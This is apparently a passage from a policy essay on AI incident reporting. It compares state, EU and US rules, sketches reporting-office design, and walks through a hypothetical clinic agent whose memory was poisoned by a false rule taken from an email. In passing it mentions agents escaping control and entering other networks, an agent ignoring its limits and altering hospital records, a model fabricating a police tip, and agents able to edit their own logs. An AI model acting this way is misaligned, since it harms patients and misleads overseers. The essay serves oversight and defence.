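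Constantin writes that Michael described progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on November 12, but the standards were not finished. In the meantime, companies decide how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). OpenAI published its own framework in September, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Such a framework may be sensible, but the company can change it after an embarrassing incident.

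The government has meanwhile moved from threats toward reassurance. *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (Marchive, 2026) reports that in November the task force encouraged regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. A memo dated December 7 gives federal agencies 12 months to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats voluntarily and to propose ways to reduce the liability that sharing can create. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing* (Stan, 2026) adds that companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report.

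The December memo concerns incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, whereas the October statement said disclosure was not optional. Before they send anything, a company's lawyers will want to know which description applies, and whether the memo protects a developer whose own agent carried out the attack or only companies that are attacked. On December 3 the Justice Department said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI but would prosecute misconduct involving it (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

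The makeup of the task force causes two further problems. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. The FAA handed its pilots' reports to NASA to keep reporting separate from enforcement. The second problem is that CISA, which helped write the October guidance, is not on the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said that without CISA, the group could have trouble working with power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure.

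| Rule | Breach of Hugging Face | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Below the threshold, officials said | Probably below it |
| New York's RAISE Act, not yet in force | Probably below the threshold | Probably below it |
| EU AI Act | OpenAI notified the EU | Probably no serious incident |
| October guidance (voluntary) | Almost certainly a control incident | Control incident |
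| White House statement (no stated penalty) | Would have to be disclosed | Had to be disclosed |

The rules that fit these incidents best are therefore the ones that no official can clearly enforce.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief proposes changes to the state and EU laws:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
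3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbors that encourage early, candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation addresses the incidents of 2026 most directly, because they happened in tests. The fourth would help victims, because a company that finds signs of an intruder in its logs may not be able to tell whether it is a criminal or a developer's runaway agent, and so may not know whether to call the police or the developer.

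Reporting every near miss separately could be a heavy burden. Suppose ten developers each run a million agent tests a month, and one test in 10,000 produces a near miss, for a total of 1,000 a month. If each report took an engineer a full day, the ten companies would need about 50 engineers working on reports full-time, and the receiving body would have to read them all. But many near misses will have the same cause. If the 1,000 had only 40 causes, and the companies filed one report for each cause with a count attached, two engineers could write them. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries already track near misses routinely, while no widely used system does so for AI.

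The objection about liability is harder to answer. A candid report may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. As Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor would find that information as useful as an engineer would. A federal safe harbor would not by itself stop a state attorney general or an injured customer from suing.

Lawmakers could limit the problem by protecting the report but not the underlying facts. In aviation, federal law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about a crash out of lawsuits for damages, but families can still sue and prove what happened with other evidence. An AI law could treat investigators' findings the same way and leave the developer's logs available to courts. If the logs were protected too, a company could report a failure just to keep evidence from its victims. GovAI proposes only a pilot of safe harbors, which is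 wise because nobody knows how much protection developers would need to report candidly.

The seventh recommendation conflicts with the need for secrecy, because a useful account of how an agent escaped could help attackers or show competitors how the developer trains its models. If developers share only the general lesson until they have fixed the fault, the public can't check the details, which is one reason to want independent investigators. But few people have the skills to investigate, and many of them work for AI companies or take money from them. Matias and Zhang ask for strong standards for documenting and minimizing these conflicts of interest.

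### Reports from workers, the public and AI agents

When a developer decides not to report an incident, an employee may still think it should be reported. In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, opened a confidential portal for AI workers (Laguerre, 2026, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports*). The portal should suit an engineer who has seen managers hide a problem, but an engineer who caused the problem may hesitate to report it to an official who enforces the law.

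SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but only those whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer outside that group who notices a strange log entry has to rely on more general whistleblower law. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but a nurse who sees an AI system go wrong can't know whether its developer has lost control of it or the hospital has set it up badly. A public form should ask her what she saw and let the staff who read it decide the legal category.

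Two new hotlines accept reports from AI agents about other agents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). This could help because agents increasingly work with other companies' agents, and one may notice misbehavior hours before a person reads the logs. But an agent's report has all the weaknesses of an anonymous tip and some new ones. Anthropic's model made up a sighting for the Philadelphia police, and an attacker could instruct thousands of agents to accuse a competitor's product. Even honest agents may be unreliable at confirming each other's reports if they run on the same model, since they will tend to make the same mistakes.

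An agent that reports another agent to a hotline without its operator's permission could itself become the subject of a report, because the October guidance gives unauthorized communication with outsiders as an example of a control incident. Operators could avoid this by deciding in advance whether their agents may use a hotline and what they may disclose. Until the hotlines publish how many of their reports prove correct, a report from an agent is best treated as a reason to check the logs.

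### Open models and deployed agents

California and New York define the models they regulate largely by how much computing power or money went into training them. Matias and Zhang argue that this leaves out much of the danger. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another. This worm changes its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer would probably never know, because the model would be running on other people's machines.

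Matias and Zhang also note that by early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and that half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments. The harm an agent can do depends on what it can access as well as how capable its model is. A less capable model that can make payments from a hospital's bank account may be more dangerous than a more capable one that can only answer questions. Matias and Zhang would therefore consider an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it works, and collect reports from everyone between the developer and the user.

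The case for starting with the largest developers is that there are few of them, they have the staff to comply, and they build the most capable models. Such companies could have reported all the incidents that alarmed officials in 2026. A reporting duty on every business that uses an agent would reach dentists and small shops, most of which could not tell a control incident from an ordinary bug. It would also produce many weak reports, a problem bank regulators know well. The EU's approach to high-risk systems is a reasonable middle course because it depends on what a system does, not on the size of the company behind it. Requiring reports for sensitive uses and offering everyone else an easy voluntary form would address most of Matias and Zhang's concerns.

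Neither approach solves the problem of open models, since a criminal will not report his own worm. Its victims might report it, but they would describe it as a cyberattack, and the receiving body would learn that AI was involved only if the reporting form included a question about it.

### How many offices one incident could reach

Suppose a California developer sells hospitals an agent that sorts emergency patients. Once all the rules are in force, the agent ignores its limits and alters records at one hospital in New York and another in France. Patients at both are seriously hurt, and others are still in danger.

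| Who should hear | Why | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Police or another safety authority | SB 53 | 24 hours |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | 15 days |
| New York's DIGIT | RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Office | AI Act, general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| A French authority | AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or less for a death or lost infrastructure |
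| The White House task force | October 9 statement | Immediately |
| NIST, the NSA and CISA | October guidance | Voluntary |

The developer therefore has to notify nine public bodies, five of them by law. With the two hospitals, it has 11 notices to send while its engineers are still trying to stop the agent. The hospitals may have to tell their own regulators, and each additional EU country where patients are hurt could add another authority. If governments set up the exchange that Singapore has proposed, some of these offices would also forward the report to each other.

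California's law offers a partial remedy by letting the state accept compliance with a federal reporting standard at least as strict as its own, so Michael's system could eventually replace one of the notices. The developer could also write a single factual account, giving the time, the product and what the hospitals should switch off, and attach it to every form. It should put the same reference number on all nine forms so that nobody counts them as separate failures.

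## Design rules drawn from comparing the cases

The nine reporting systems below differ in who reports, who checks and what happens afterwards.

| System | Who reports | Must they? | Who receives | Who checks | Duplicates | What is kept | What reporters hear back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion centers' intelligence reports, 2009–2010 | DHS officials at the centers | Quotas | DHS headquarters | Up to four offices | Some got through | Cancelled drafts, for a year or more | Reviewers' comments |
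| Police suspicious activity reports, to 2013 | Police, through fusion centers | No | Other centers and the FBI | Center staff, then the FBI | Two overlapping systems | Up to 180 days at the FBI after it finds no link to terrorism | No formal notice of corrections |
| Cyber threat sharing | Companies and agencies | No | Sharing centers and CISA | Analysts, or only software | Analysts compare with earlier reports | Technical signs, mostly without names | Other members' indicators |
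| Bank suspicious activity reports | Banks, casinos, brokers | Yes | FinCEN | Police, if a search finds the report | A search by name groups them | Names, accounts and reasons | Usually nothing |
| CyberTipline | Online platforms | Yes | NCMEC, then police | NCMEC staff, then police | Software recognizes known files | Fingerprints of known files | Some complaints about missing details |
| AI developers' police referrals | Company reviewers | No clear duty | Police | The company, then police | No published method | Depends on the company | Nothing published |
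| Aviation | Pilots, controllers, other staff | No | NASA | Expert analysts | Analysts combine them | Selected reports, without names | A receipt and published lessons |
| Public AI databases | Anyone, or software that scans the news | No | Editors | Editors or software | Articles grouped by incident | Published articles | A public entry |
| Government AI rules | Large developers | Yes | State and EU offices | The same offices | No shared number | Mostly confidential reports | No duty to share lessons |

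No reporter in any of the nine systems routinely learns whether anyone acted on the report. The systems differ most in how hard they push people to report. Quotas and fines brought in many weak reports, while several voluntary schemes lost members or never attracted them. Aviation is the main exception, because a pilot who reports gains some protection from punishment.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) adds evidence from health care for combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. Voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

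### Three channels and one form

An AI reporting system needs separate channels for urgent warnings, lessons and misuse reports, so that urgent warnings aren't delayed by checks that only the other two need. At DHS, putting every draft through the same review process delayed sound warnings by months.

The learning channel should protect reporters, as aviation's does. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes that NIST run a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, because NIST works closely with companies but does not enforce rules. The paper estimates that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Such a hub would suit the learning channel. The other two channels would cost extra, since each needs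 its own staff and rules, and the urgent one needs staff on duty around the clock.

The person reporting should not have to work out which channel to use. Wei and Heim write that American companies that suffer a cyberattack face at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, from 22 federal agencies. They cite the National Response Center, which the US Coast Guard runs, as a better example. It takes reports of pollution, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each one to the agency responsible.

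*FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a similar form for flaws in AI systems. Reporters start in one place, and their answers determine which experts receive the report. If the report concerns child sexual abuse material, the form warns reporters, directs them to the right authorities and restricts what they can submit.

A single form can also send a report to the wrong place. If an engineer's confidential account of a near miss reaches the office that fines her employer, she and her colleagues won't report again. The form should list the recipients before she sends it, and let her remove some if the report is voluntary. It should also forward reports without storing them, to limit what a break-in like BlueLeaks could expose.

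Many people will never look for a government reporting form. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency only 10%. Companies that sell AI products therefore need a report button and a duty to forward reports that meet the threshold.

### A threshold with worked examples

If a law asks only for "serious" incidents, each company decides what is serious, as car manufacturers did with safety defects. Published examples leave less room for that, and they also help an honest engineer who isn't sure. For an AI system they might look like this:

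| Event | What to report |
|---|---|
| An agent has entered another company's network and is still there | Report at once, by phone if necessary |
| A hospital's system suggested ten times the right dose, and the patient fell ill | Report within three days |
| A pharmacist caught the same error in time | Include it in a monthly summary |
| One fault caused 300 near misses | Report it once, with the number |
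| A chatbot gave the wrong opening hours for a museum | Nothing |
| No example fits, but other users of the system would want to know | Report it and let the receiving body decide |

The threshold for reporting near misses can be low because the reports are short. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly suggests that reporters should supply more documentation for more severe incidents, and that governments should keep adjusting the requirements.

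A company's lawyers may treat the examples as a complete list, much as companies exploited the exemption for encrypted data. The last row of the table is meant to prevent this, and the receiving body should add examples every year from the cases that confused people.

### Incident numbers, sources and corrections

The receiving body should give each incident a number as soon as the first report arrives. Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters quote this number in later reports and mark those reports as follow-up or final. Other agencies and databases should use the same number. Staff will have some extra work when two early reports about the same incident receive different numbers and have to be joined later.

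Each claim also needs a note of where it came from, such as "I saw this," "the logs show this" or "the supplier told us." The note prevents circular reporting and takes a minute or two to write. If the source is confidential, the office can use the same code each time that source appears. Readers can then see that two reports rest on one person without learning who it is. In a small team, however, even a code may reveal who the source is.

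To correct a report, the office has to know who received it. It should keep a list of recipients, send each correction to all of them, and ask them to tell anyone they forwarded the original to. Missouri withdrew its militia report without being able to do this. The list is sensitive because it shows who knew about a danger and when. People would learn to ignore corrections if the office often sent small ones, so it should send one only if it changes what a reader ought to do.

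### How long to keep reports

Every report, even a rejected one, should have a deletion date from the day it arrives, and anyone who wants to extend that date should have to give a reason. Otherwise files pile up, as the old bulletins in BlueLeaks and DHS's cancelled drafts did.

Deleting records too soon destroys evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic stored users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Some approved OpenAI and Anthropic customers could arrange for the companies to store nothing, which would leave an investigator nothing to read. Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false murder tip, so a 30-day limit on those test logs would have erased it first.

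Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an incident needs investigation. They would also allow longer storage from the start for risky actions, such as an agent making purchases from a user's account. This seems better than a single limit, though developers would then keep the most sensitive logs the longest.

### Reviewers with authority and measures of use

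Reviewers should be able to return a poor report, require its author to take more training, and affect the author's performance rating. DHS's reviewers lacked that power over many of the authors whose drafts they cancelled. Where the law requires companies to report, the receiving body could refuse to count a report that lacks essential details. That rule would have given Amazon a reason to include the fingerprints it already had.

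Some reviewers may reject reports to bury unwelcome news, so a second person should reread a sample of the rejected reports. Reviewers should not be able to reject reports from nurses and others who report voluntarily, because those people would stop reporting.

The office should judge itself by what people did with its reports. It could measure how many warnings led someone to change a setting, how quickly the first warning went out, and how many corrections arrived. Counting reports is much easier, but that is how DHS ended up with quotas. Measuring use takes recipients' time, so the office might ask them about only 50 randomly chosen reports every three months.

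Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents mixes three things: how willing people are to report, how much they use the system, and how often its use causes harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but some of the 2025 entries covered many people, and the 12 together represented between 10,000 and 110,000 conversations.

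The number of entries had therefore risen sixfold, and the number of recorded conversations at least 5,000-fold. Neither figure shows whether chatbots had become more dangerous to the people who confided in them. Answering that question also requires an estimate of how many such conversations took place each year.

Reporters should also learn what came of their reports. Croxton and colleagues would also give contributors earlier or fuller access to the hub's data, which would reduce free-riding. A small hospital with nothing to report would then see less than a large company, so urgent warnings should go to everyone.

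### When reports exceed capacity

Suppose an AI incident office receives 200 reports a week and has five reviewers, who can each read 30 a week. Together they can read 150, so the backlog grows by 50 a week and reaches 2,600 after a year. If the reviewers always take the oldest report first, a new one will then wait more than 17 weeks, however urgent it is.

| What the office does from the first week | Reports waiting after a year | What it may lose |
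|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,600 | Any warning that is useful for only a few weeks |
| Hires two more reviewers | 0 | Money, and some consistency between reviewers |
| Merges 60 duplicates a week | 0 | Details found only in the second report; new failures merged by mistake |
| Raises the threshold, so that 60 fewer reports arrive | 0 | Early signs of serious faults |
| Sorts all 200 by urgency first | 3,640 | Serious reports that someone sorts wrongly |

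Hiring reviewers loses the least information, but it clears a backlog slowly. If the office waits a year before hiring two reviewers, it can then read 210 reports a week, only 10 more than arrive, and will need five years to catch up. With four new reviewers, it would catch up in about 37 weeks.

Merging duplicate reports takes little work because software can suggest the matches, but a duplicate may contain something new. In an FAA database of collisions with wildlife that Wei and Heim describe, staff of the agency's air traffic organization added information to 7% of the reports, and all of those reports had also come from other sources. The office should therefore keep both texts under one number. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that software handling automatic alerts inside companies may group repeats but must never hide severe alerts or new kinds of problem. The same limit would suit incident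 reports.

A higher threshold does the most lasting damage, because the office can't go back and look for reports that nobody sent. If two of the 60 reports a higher threshold prevents each week would have contained early signs of a serious fault, the office loses 104 such signs a year.

For the last row of the table, suppose sorting a report takes a tenth as long as a full review. Sorting all 200 then takes as long as 20 reviews and leaves time for 130. The backlog therefore grows faster than it would without sorting, but it consists of the reports that seemed least urgent. If ten reports a week are serious and the sorters recognize nine of them, the backlog will contain 52 serious reports by the end of the year. Reading a few reports from it at random each week would help the office estimate how many it is missing.

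The measures work best together. If the people sorting reports also merge the 60 duplicates, 140 reports need a full review. One extra reviewer raises the office's capacity to 180 reviews, or 160 after accounting for the time spent sorting. The office then has room for 20 more reviews in a busy week and can keep its threshold unchanged.

### One agent incident, field by field

Suppose a cancer clinic uses an AI agent to manage its calendar. On the evening of Monday, March 1, a manager asks the agent to remove duplicate appointments. It cancels 140 appointments, but 131 of them were not duplicates. On Wednesday a patient calls to ask why her chemotherapy is no longer on the calendar, and a nurse presses the report button in the software.

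The form follows the template Sidhu and colleagues propose, plus a field for the source. The nurse can mark a date as known, estimated or unknown. She describes what the system did, and can leave the cause to someone who has seen the logs. Six days later the software's supplier files a follow-up.

| Field | Nurse's report, March 3 | Supplier's report, March 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident number | The office issues one | The same number |
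| Start | Estimated: March 2 | Known: March 1, 8:40 p.m. |
| Detection | Known: March 3 | Known: March 3 |
| End | Unknown | Known: March 3, when the clinic switched the agent off |
| What the system did | Cancelled appointments that were not duplicates | Cancelled 140 appointments, 131 of them genuine |
| System | Product name; version unknown | Product, version and underlying model |
| People affected | At least one missed chemotherapy | 131 patients, four of whom missed treatment |
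| Suspected cause | Unknown, perhaps Sunday's update | A false rule in the agent's memory |
| Source | What the nurse and a patient saw | The supplier's logs |

Patients elsewhere could still miss treatment, so the form sends the nurse's report to the urgent channel. Within two hours the office tells the 80 other clinics that use the product to stop the agent from cancelling appointments. The warning states that one nurse has seen the problem and suspects Sunday's update, and that nobody has checked the logs yet.

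The supplier finds the real cause because it logged more than the conversation. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to list what investigators need to know after an attack on an agent. Much of the list separates what an agent was able to do from what it did. For the clinic's agent, the logs contain:

- **Tools:** The agent could read email, send messages and edit the calendar. On March 1 it used only the calendar.
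- **Autonomy:** By design, it asked for approval before cancelling more than ten appointments. The manager had switched this off in January.
- **Delegation:** The manager instructed the main agent, which passed the job to a second agent. The second agent acted with the manager's permissions.
- **Memory:** Before starting, the main agent read a rule that any appointment without a confirmed phone number was a duplicate. It had saved the rule on February 8, from an email.

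If engineers had seen only the March 1 conversation, they might have blamed the model and retrained it, and the false rule would have stayed in the memory. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of such incidents into three groups, which suggest different repairs: the system's design, the agent's surroundings, and the agent's own errors. In this case, the design let text from an email become a rule, the email was misleading, and the agent failed to notice that the "duplicates" belonged to different patients.

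EU law requires some operators to keep logs for at least six months but, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, doesn't specify that the logs must cover tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. Six months may also be too short if an attacker plants false information gradually. If the email had arrived the previous summer, its record might have been deleted by March.

The supplier's report includes the order of the agent's actions, with codes in place of the patients' names, and the supplier keeps the full log for investigators. Limiting the report in this way matters for security as well as privacy. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company just to force it to reveal secrets in the report that follows.

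Investigators also have to trust the log. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an operator's own record to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, in contrast to a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. It proposes adding a record from secure hardware, which would show that the log came from the right machine but not that every entry is true. This would be excessive for a clinic's calendar, but it makes more sense for a developer testing an agent that can edit its own logs.

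The logs show that Sunday's update was harmless. Some clinics have gone back to the previous version and believe they are safe, but the agent's memory may still contain the false rule. The office sends a correction to all 80 clinics, asking them to delete the rule and switch approvals back on.

On March 11 a clinic in Dublin reports that the same product has cancelled appointments there, and finds the same rule in its agent's memory. The office gives this report its own number because it is a separate event, but links the two events under one cause. It files a newspaper story about the first clinic under the first number. An editor notes that the story relies on the supplier's statement, so nobody treats it as further confirmation.

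A month later, the office asks the 80 clinics what they did. It learns that 61 have switched approvals back on, and it calls the other 19. It also tells the nurse what her report changed, then deletes her name.

### When the report names a person

The two clinics compare their emails and find that both came from the same sender. A chatbot company reads the office's published account, searches its records, and finds a user who asked its model to write a very similar email. The company now has to decide whether to file a misuse report, and many of the rules for misuse reports are different.

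| | Incident report | Misuse report |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Harm or a near miss, even if the cause is unknown | Evidence of a plan, threat or attack in what the person wrote or did |
| Recipients | Anyone who could prevent a repeat | Trained police officers |
| If the reporter is unsure | Report, and describe the doubt | Ask a second reviewer first, unless someone is in immediate danger |
| Names | Remove them | Keep the suspect's and remove other people's where possible |
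| Rejected reports | Keep without names, to learn from | Delete after some months unless a named person justifies keeping them |
| Corrections | Tell every recipient what changed | Also require recipients to clear the person's record |
| Measure of use | Repairs made | What police found, including how often the person was harmless |

The stricter rules take time and may lose a useful note, but they protect innocent people. This protection matters most if fines create pressure to over-report, as the crying wolf model describes.

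The police need the technical facts about the clinics, so the misuse report should include the incident number. The incident database should not link back to the misuse report, or anyone with access to the database could find the suspect. The database entry needs to record only that the false rule came from an email that someone may have sent deliberately.

The user may turn out to be a computer security teacher who wrote the email as an example for students, one of whom sent it. In that case, the police should clear the teacher's record, and the company should delete its note. The clinics' incident entries stay as they are, because the agent will still accept a rule from a stranger's email until the supplier fixes that flaw.
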